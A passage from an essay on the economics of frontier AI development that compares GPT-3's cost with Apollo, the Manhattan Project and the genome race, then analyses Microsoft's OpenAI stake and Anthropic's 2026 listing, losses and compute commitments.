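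Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 prices, and also peaked at 0.4% of output. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, puts the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights, at $28 billion. The same share of the economy in 2020 would have been $717 billion, more than 14,000 times the cost of GPT-3's compute. NASA could test its equipment mission by mission and cancel later flights, so it had more chances to stop than the builders of the bomb. Taxpayers would have borne the loss if either project had failed, and neither needed a customer other than the government.

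### Why no government went first

No government trained a frontier language model before OpenAI, although the United States had the computing power to do so. In 2018 the US Department of Energy opened Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with about 27,600 V100 GPUs, nearly three times as many as Microsoft's machine for OpenAI. At the speed Lambda assumed, all of Summit could have trained GPT-3 in less than five days. But scientists had to compete for time on it, and someone would have had to argue that a language model mattered more than their projects.

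Stine's comparison suggests why that would have been difficult. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each answered a threat from a foreign rival, had a goal that anyone could understand, and produced something for the government's own use. Federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had several conflicting goals and had to produce technology that people would buy. It cost $118 billion in 2008 prices over 35 years, more than Apollo, and most observers consider it less successful. One part of it, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported projects too risky for industry. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

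In 2019 a large language model was more like synthetic fuel than a Moon rocket. Its likely users were businesses and the public, and nobody could say in advance what it would be able to do. Lower prediction error would also have been a poor goal to present to Congress. These reasons may explain why governments did not fund such a model, but this is an inference, because no government has published an account of considering one and rejecting it.

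OpenAI's founders expected governments to become involved. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Emails published by OpenAI show that Brockman replied with the three-stage plan that ended in a government project. Beside that last stage he wrote only "when: ??". The exchange suggests that foreign competition was the reason for the government stage, but Brockman evidently thought that private money would have to come first.

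### The race for the human genome

Governments and private investors have also competed directly. American agencies and their foreign partners began the Human Genome Project in 1990, planning to sequence the human genome in 15 years for $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that aimed to do it in three years for about $300 million. Celera planned to break the whole genome into small fragments and have computers reassemble them, while the public project first mapped larger pieces. Many scientists doubted that Celera's method would work on a genome as long as a human's.

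The public project responded by bringing forward its own draft, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion. Celera's budget understates the full cost of its research, because the company also used the public project's freely available data. Celera had hoped to sell subscriptions to its database, but the free data hurt that business, and by 2002 the company was turning to drug development.

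Private money entered genome sequencing after eight years of public work. In language models private money came first, and no government reacted to GPT-3 with anything like the urgency that Celera provoked. France supported BLOOM, but on a far smaller scale. Like the public genome, BLOOM was free to download, which made it harder for companies to sell something similar.

No other project in the table both used as small a share of its sponsor's resources as GPT-3 and began earning revenue as soon.

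| Case | Outlay beside resources | Payment in stages? | Technical result predictable? | Value of assets after failure | Time to revenue | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Under half a day of Microsoft's profit | Mostly | Error yes, abilities no | High for Microsoft's computer, low for the model | Under a year | Mainly Microsoft |
| Leading-edge chip factories | 30–50% of TSMC's yearly revenue | By generation | Fairly | Moderate: older chips or sale of the factory | Several years | Chipmaker |
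| ASML's research programme | About 1% of Intel's yearly research and factory spending | Yes, over five years | No | Research results and ASML shares | Years | ASML and three customers |
| Boeing 747 | About 12 times yearly profit | Hardly | Partly: weight and engines caused trouble | Low | Nearly four years, apart from deposits | Shareholders, banks, workers |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 3.5 times net worth | Hardly | Partly: the engine caused trouble | Low | About four years, apart from deposits | Shareholders, British taxpayers |
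| Iridium | Over $5 billion from many backers | Hardly | Yes | 0.5% of cost | Years | Investors and lenders |
| Railways, 1840s | 7.3% of national output in 1847 | Yes, but half a line was useless | Yes, though costs overran | Low for shareholders, high for later users | Several years | Mostly ordinary shareholders |
| Optical fibre, 1990s | About 1% of a year's national output | Yes, by route | Yes | Low at first, useful for decades | Years for most lines | Investors and lenders |
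| AI data centres after 2022 | $364–400 billion planned in 2025 | Yes, by site | Computers yes, future models partly | Chips lose value fast, buildings slowly | Soon, if customers are waiting | Technology companies and their lenders |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% of national output at peak | Hardly | No, hence two routes | Plants useful to the state | None needed | Taxpayers |
| Apollo | 0.4% of national output at peak | Yes, by mission | Partly | Low outside space flight | None needed | Taxpayers |
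| Human Genome Project | $3 billion planned over 15 years | Yes | Fairly | Partial data still useful | None needed | Taxpayers and charities |
| Celera | About $300 million | Partly | Disputed | Machines and data | Soon, from subscriptions | Shareholders |

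## What the early spending earned, and for whom

Microsoft promised OpenAI $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and by November 2026 its stake was worth roughly $285 billion. The returns show who gained from the early models, but they are weaker evidence of whether the backers judged the odds well, because a poor bet can also win. If twenty laboratories had each had an independent 5% chance of building something so valuable, there would have been a 64% chance that at least one succeeded, and people would now be studying the winner, whichever it was.

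### What Microsoft holds

Published values for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI differ mainly because OpenAI's valuation has risen while new investment has diluted existing holders' shares. In the restructuring of October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake the two companies valued at $135 billion. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which cut each existing holder's share by about a seventh. In November it began another round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

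| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Microsoft's share | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 27% | $135 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about 23% | about $197 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about 23% | about $285 billion |

The last two rows are estimates that assume Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares. By the same arithmetic, the OpenAI Foundation's stake, originally 26%, was worth about $190 billion in March, close to the $200 billion Altman mentioned in court in May.

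Microsoft's accounts instead start from what Microsoft paid and adjust for its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so the figure can be far below what a buyer would pay. The market value is uncertain too, because the latest investors bought only a small part of the company, and Microsoft could hardly sell its whole stake at the price they paid. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives the total raised by 12 November as $15 billion, or 1.2% of OpenAI. OpenAI had hoped for at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but cut its plans when AI shares fell, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

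On paper, Microsoft has made about 22 times its money. An investment that either pays that much or loses everything breaks even at a 4.6% chance of success. But the 2023 terms capped Microsoft's return at $92 billion plus yearly increases, so it needed a 14% chance to break even. Much of its gain therefore comes from the removal of the cap in 2025, which it could not have counted on when it invested.

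The old cap mattered even more for the first investors. It limited Khosla's firm to $5 billion, which a stake of only 0.4% would be worth at OpenAI's latest valuation. The firm's original investment bought about 5% of the company.

### Revenue from a customer that Microsoft funds

OpenAI also pays Microsoft for computing and gives it a share of sales. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts the figure for the next three months at $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. So Hood was right in 2019 that Azure would make real money if OpenAI succeeded.

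Microsoft does not publish its margin on this revenue, so the profit is unknown. The year's revenue plus the $9.5 billion that Wetter counted up to March 2025 comes to about $34 billion by June 2026, excluding the spring of 2025. Wetter put Microsoft's spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion by the same date. The two totals may not cover the same things, and much of the spending went on data centres that will earn money for years. Still, most of Microsoft's gain so far is in the value of its OpenAI shares, which it has not sold.

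Nadella's fear of dependence has also come true to some extent. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). In June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the year. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, its sales to the company and the money it is owed would lose value together.

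### Anthropic's accounts

Much less was public about the leading laboratories' finances before 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. It added third-quarter results a week later. The revenue figures and operating results (revenue minus the costs of running the business) below come from *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

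| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | loss of $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | loss of $693 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $567 million |

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On those figures, it had used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach sales of $17 billion a quarter. That is a lot compared with the cost of GPT-3, but not compared with Iridium, which spent more than half as much before it carried its first call.

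Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Mowshowitz calls it profitable because $3.9 billion more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, writes that it is losing money. Figures in the filing support both views, because cash flow and operating profit measure different things. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. "Close to breaking even" seems the fairest description for 2026.

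### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $10 million with a note convertible into one million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $90, the note is worth $90 million. The company must then record the $80 million increase in what it owes as a loss. The loss involves no cash payment and results only from the rise in the share price.

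The entry still records a real transfer. The noteholder will get $90 million of shares for $10 million, so the other shareholders will own less of the company than if it had sold ordinary shares at the new price. Amazon was one of the main winners at Anthropic, having bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice. Once the notes become shares, the company no longer records a loss when the share price rises.

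### What Anthropic is worth

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised in a first public sale. The shares opened at $111.50, fell to $82.79 by 25 November and were back up to $111.78 on 2 December.

Anthropic's value depends on the date and on which shares one counts. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, calculates that the company was worth $1.08 trillion on 25 November counting only issued shares, and $1.5 trillion counting also all the shares it had promised to employees, noteholders and others. OpenAI's valuation fell between the two figures. The higher figure is probably the better comparison, since private valuations like OpenAI's usually include promised shares.

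Early investors cannot yet turn most of this into cash. Only about 8.6% of the issued shares were available to trade, and insiders held billions more that they could not sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The first release, on 15 December, covers up to 303 million shares. FTX's creditors had already sold their stake of nearly 8% for $1.34 billion. If they had kept it and new shares had diluted it to 2%, it would have been worth about $30 billion at the offer price.

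A high valuation is also a forecast that may prove wrong. PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify the $965 billion valuation at which it raised money in the spring, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. From the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow by more than 50% every year. This is possible, since Anthropic grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but justifying the offer price would take even more.

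### Did going first give OpenAI a lasting lead?

In May 2020 OpenAI was ahead of Google and DeepMind, Facebook was further behind, and Anthropic did not exist.

By late 2026 OpenAI was still one of the leaders but no longer clearly ahead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier it had ranked another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first, though only selected users could try it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's for the first time, after advances in programming and cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic did badly against OpenAI in the third quarter. With the order changing this often, OpenAI's head start of 2020 cannot be helping its models much today. It may help its business more, because millions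 of people tried ChatGPT before any rival and many have kept using it.

Google's recovery is good evidence that a rich company can afford to start late. It could pay for several generations of models that did not lead, and it pooled its chips and researchers once its leaders decided that language models mattered. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, 55 times Cottier's estimate of the cost of GPT-3's compute, in a deal with Character.AI, which Noam Shazeer had founded after leaving Google. The deal brought Shazeer back to help lead Gemini, and Google had to pay for it partly because it had not given him the chips earlier.

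Meta had similar wealth and a similar delay, but it had no model in the top three. It spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work. So money made Google's recovery possible but did not guarantee it.

Anthropic overtook both with money from outside backers, but several of its founders had built GPT-3, so its success does not show that anyone with a rich backer could have done the same. OpenAI lost part of its lead when they left. By paying for GPT-3, OpenAI's investors had helped give the founders of its strongest competitor their experience.

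Google has also gained from Anthropic's success. According to Almazora, Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which in turn has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. A company with enough money can therefore profit from a frontier laboratory without building the best model itself.

### Start-ups that did not stay at the frontier

Looking only at OpenAI and Anthropic makes investing in laboratories seem much safer than it was. Other start-ups also had well-known researchers and large sums of money.

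| Start-up | Raised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024 and paid it about $650 million, mostly for a licence |
| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of the team in June 2024 and licensed its technology |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google hired back its founders in August 2024 in the $2.7 billion deal |
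| Stability AI | $101 million in its main round | Its chief executive left in March 2024, and new investors rescued it |
| Aleph Alpha | $500 million announced, much of it in grants and orders | It stopped competing to build the best general models in 2024 |

Adept is the clearest example of a shortage of capital. Its chief executive, David Luan, had worked at OpenAI and Google, so it did not lack skill or belief in scaling. When Luan left, the company explained that building its own general models would have required devoting a great deal of attention to raising money. Inflection had far more money and a chatbot that people liked, but the chatbot earned very little. Both companies' difficulties began after GPT-4, when competing at the frontier cost far more than it had in 2020. That later period fits Sutton's theory better than the early years do.

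Investors in these companies lost less than one might expect. Inflection's reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, and Character.AI's made a good profit, because Microsoft and Google wanted the researchers badly enough to pay their investors. For a few years, large companies in effect bought researchers' knowledge from investors, though nobody who invested in 2022 could have relied on this.

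Failures reduce the return on early laboratories as a group, but OpenAI's success seems large enough to pay for many of them. Someone who had put $13 billion into OpenAI and the same amount into each of five laboratories that failed completely would have turned $78 billion into $285 billion at OpenAI's latest price. The profit disappears only at about 21 failures for each success of that size. The calculation uses paper values and assumes an impossible portfolio, since no start-up in the table could have taken $13 billion in 2022.

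### Promises to pay

If GPT-3 had failed, its backers would have suffered a one-time loss of about $49 million in computing. According to Garfinkle, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, an average of more than $49 million a day. It has also promised to keep buying compute for many years, whether or not customers want its models.

Figures for these promises range from about $500 billion to $900 billion. The October filing put the total at $657 billion, of which Anthropic could not cancel $498 billion, according to Lee. The November version puts it at $895.4 billion, including leases and contracts signed after September. About $213.8 billion of that is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The remaining amount, about $682 billion, equals ten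 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic has a good reason to sign such contracts. Computing rented at short notice, it explains in the filing, "currently costs significantly more" than computing it ordered years ahead. Suppose that a unit of computing costs $100 if a laboratory commits in advance and $150 if it waits to see whether customers want it. The laboratory saves money by committing when

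chance that it will need the computing > 100 ÷ 150

or about 67%. These prices are invented, but the rule holds for any pair. A laboratory that is confident of demand will lock in the low price, and its confidence then becomes a fixed cost. Belief in scaling used to determine how much a laboratory would stake on one model. Now belief in future demand determines how much it will owe.

About $69.8 billion of the payments fall due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the latest rate. Anthropic could cover that from its savings. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion, about $440 billion, comes due before the end of 2030. If sales stayed at $17 billion a quarter, they would bring in about $288 billion by then. With the $131 billion in hand and the $81 billion from the listing, Anthropic would have $500 billion. It would have about $14 billion a year left after paying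 for computing to cover everything else, including staff. It spent over $3 billion on marketing alone in the first half of 2026. If sales halved, it would be about $84 billion short of its computing bill, before paying staff.

This calculation is rough. Anthropic could cancel some contracts, rent out spare capacity or sell more shares, though all three would be harder in an industry-wide slump. But it shows that a laboratory could now be unable to meet its obligations even with an excellent model and fairly steady sales.

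When new investors rescued Stability AI in 2024, suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of its debt and released it from another $300 million of future payments. Those future payments were about three times what it had raised in its main round. Anthropic's firm commitments of $682 billion are also about three times what it has raised, including the listing. Anthropic has far higher sales than Stability ever had, but its suppliers could not simply forgive a sum that large.

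Some computing suppliers are also exposed as investors. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, may add $20 billion, and expects Anthropic to pay it at least $110 billion for computing. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In 2019, the money OpenAI paid Microsoft came mostly from Microsoft's own investment. The newer contracts are several times larger than the suppliers' investments, so the rest of the money has to come from customers or new investors.

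### Money or chips

Anthropic had $131 billion to spend and paid a premium for computing at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that the supply of chips limited it more than money did. The premium also helps explain why it rushed to sign long contracts.

The companies that supply the computing are closer to their financial limits. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, compared with $139.5 billion of cash from operations in 2025. Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, compared with about $165 billion. Even companies this rich would need savings or loans to cover the difference, though it may be smaller than these figures imply because their cash from operations was growing.

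Borrowing has also become more expensive. Almazora reports that the highest bond yields in a decade had made investors wary of AI projects funded by debt. The same wariness led OpenAI to reduce its share sale. Nobody had to stop building, but this is the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe.

If spending kept growing at its historical rate, money would soon limit every developer. Anthropic's spending on compute for model development was running at about $19 billion a year in early 2026. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the cost of training frontier models, it would reach $68 billion in 2027, $238 billion in 2028 and more than $800 billion in 2029. The 2028 figure exceeds all the cash Alphabet's business produced in 2025.
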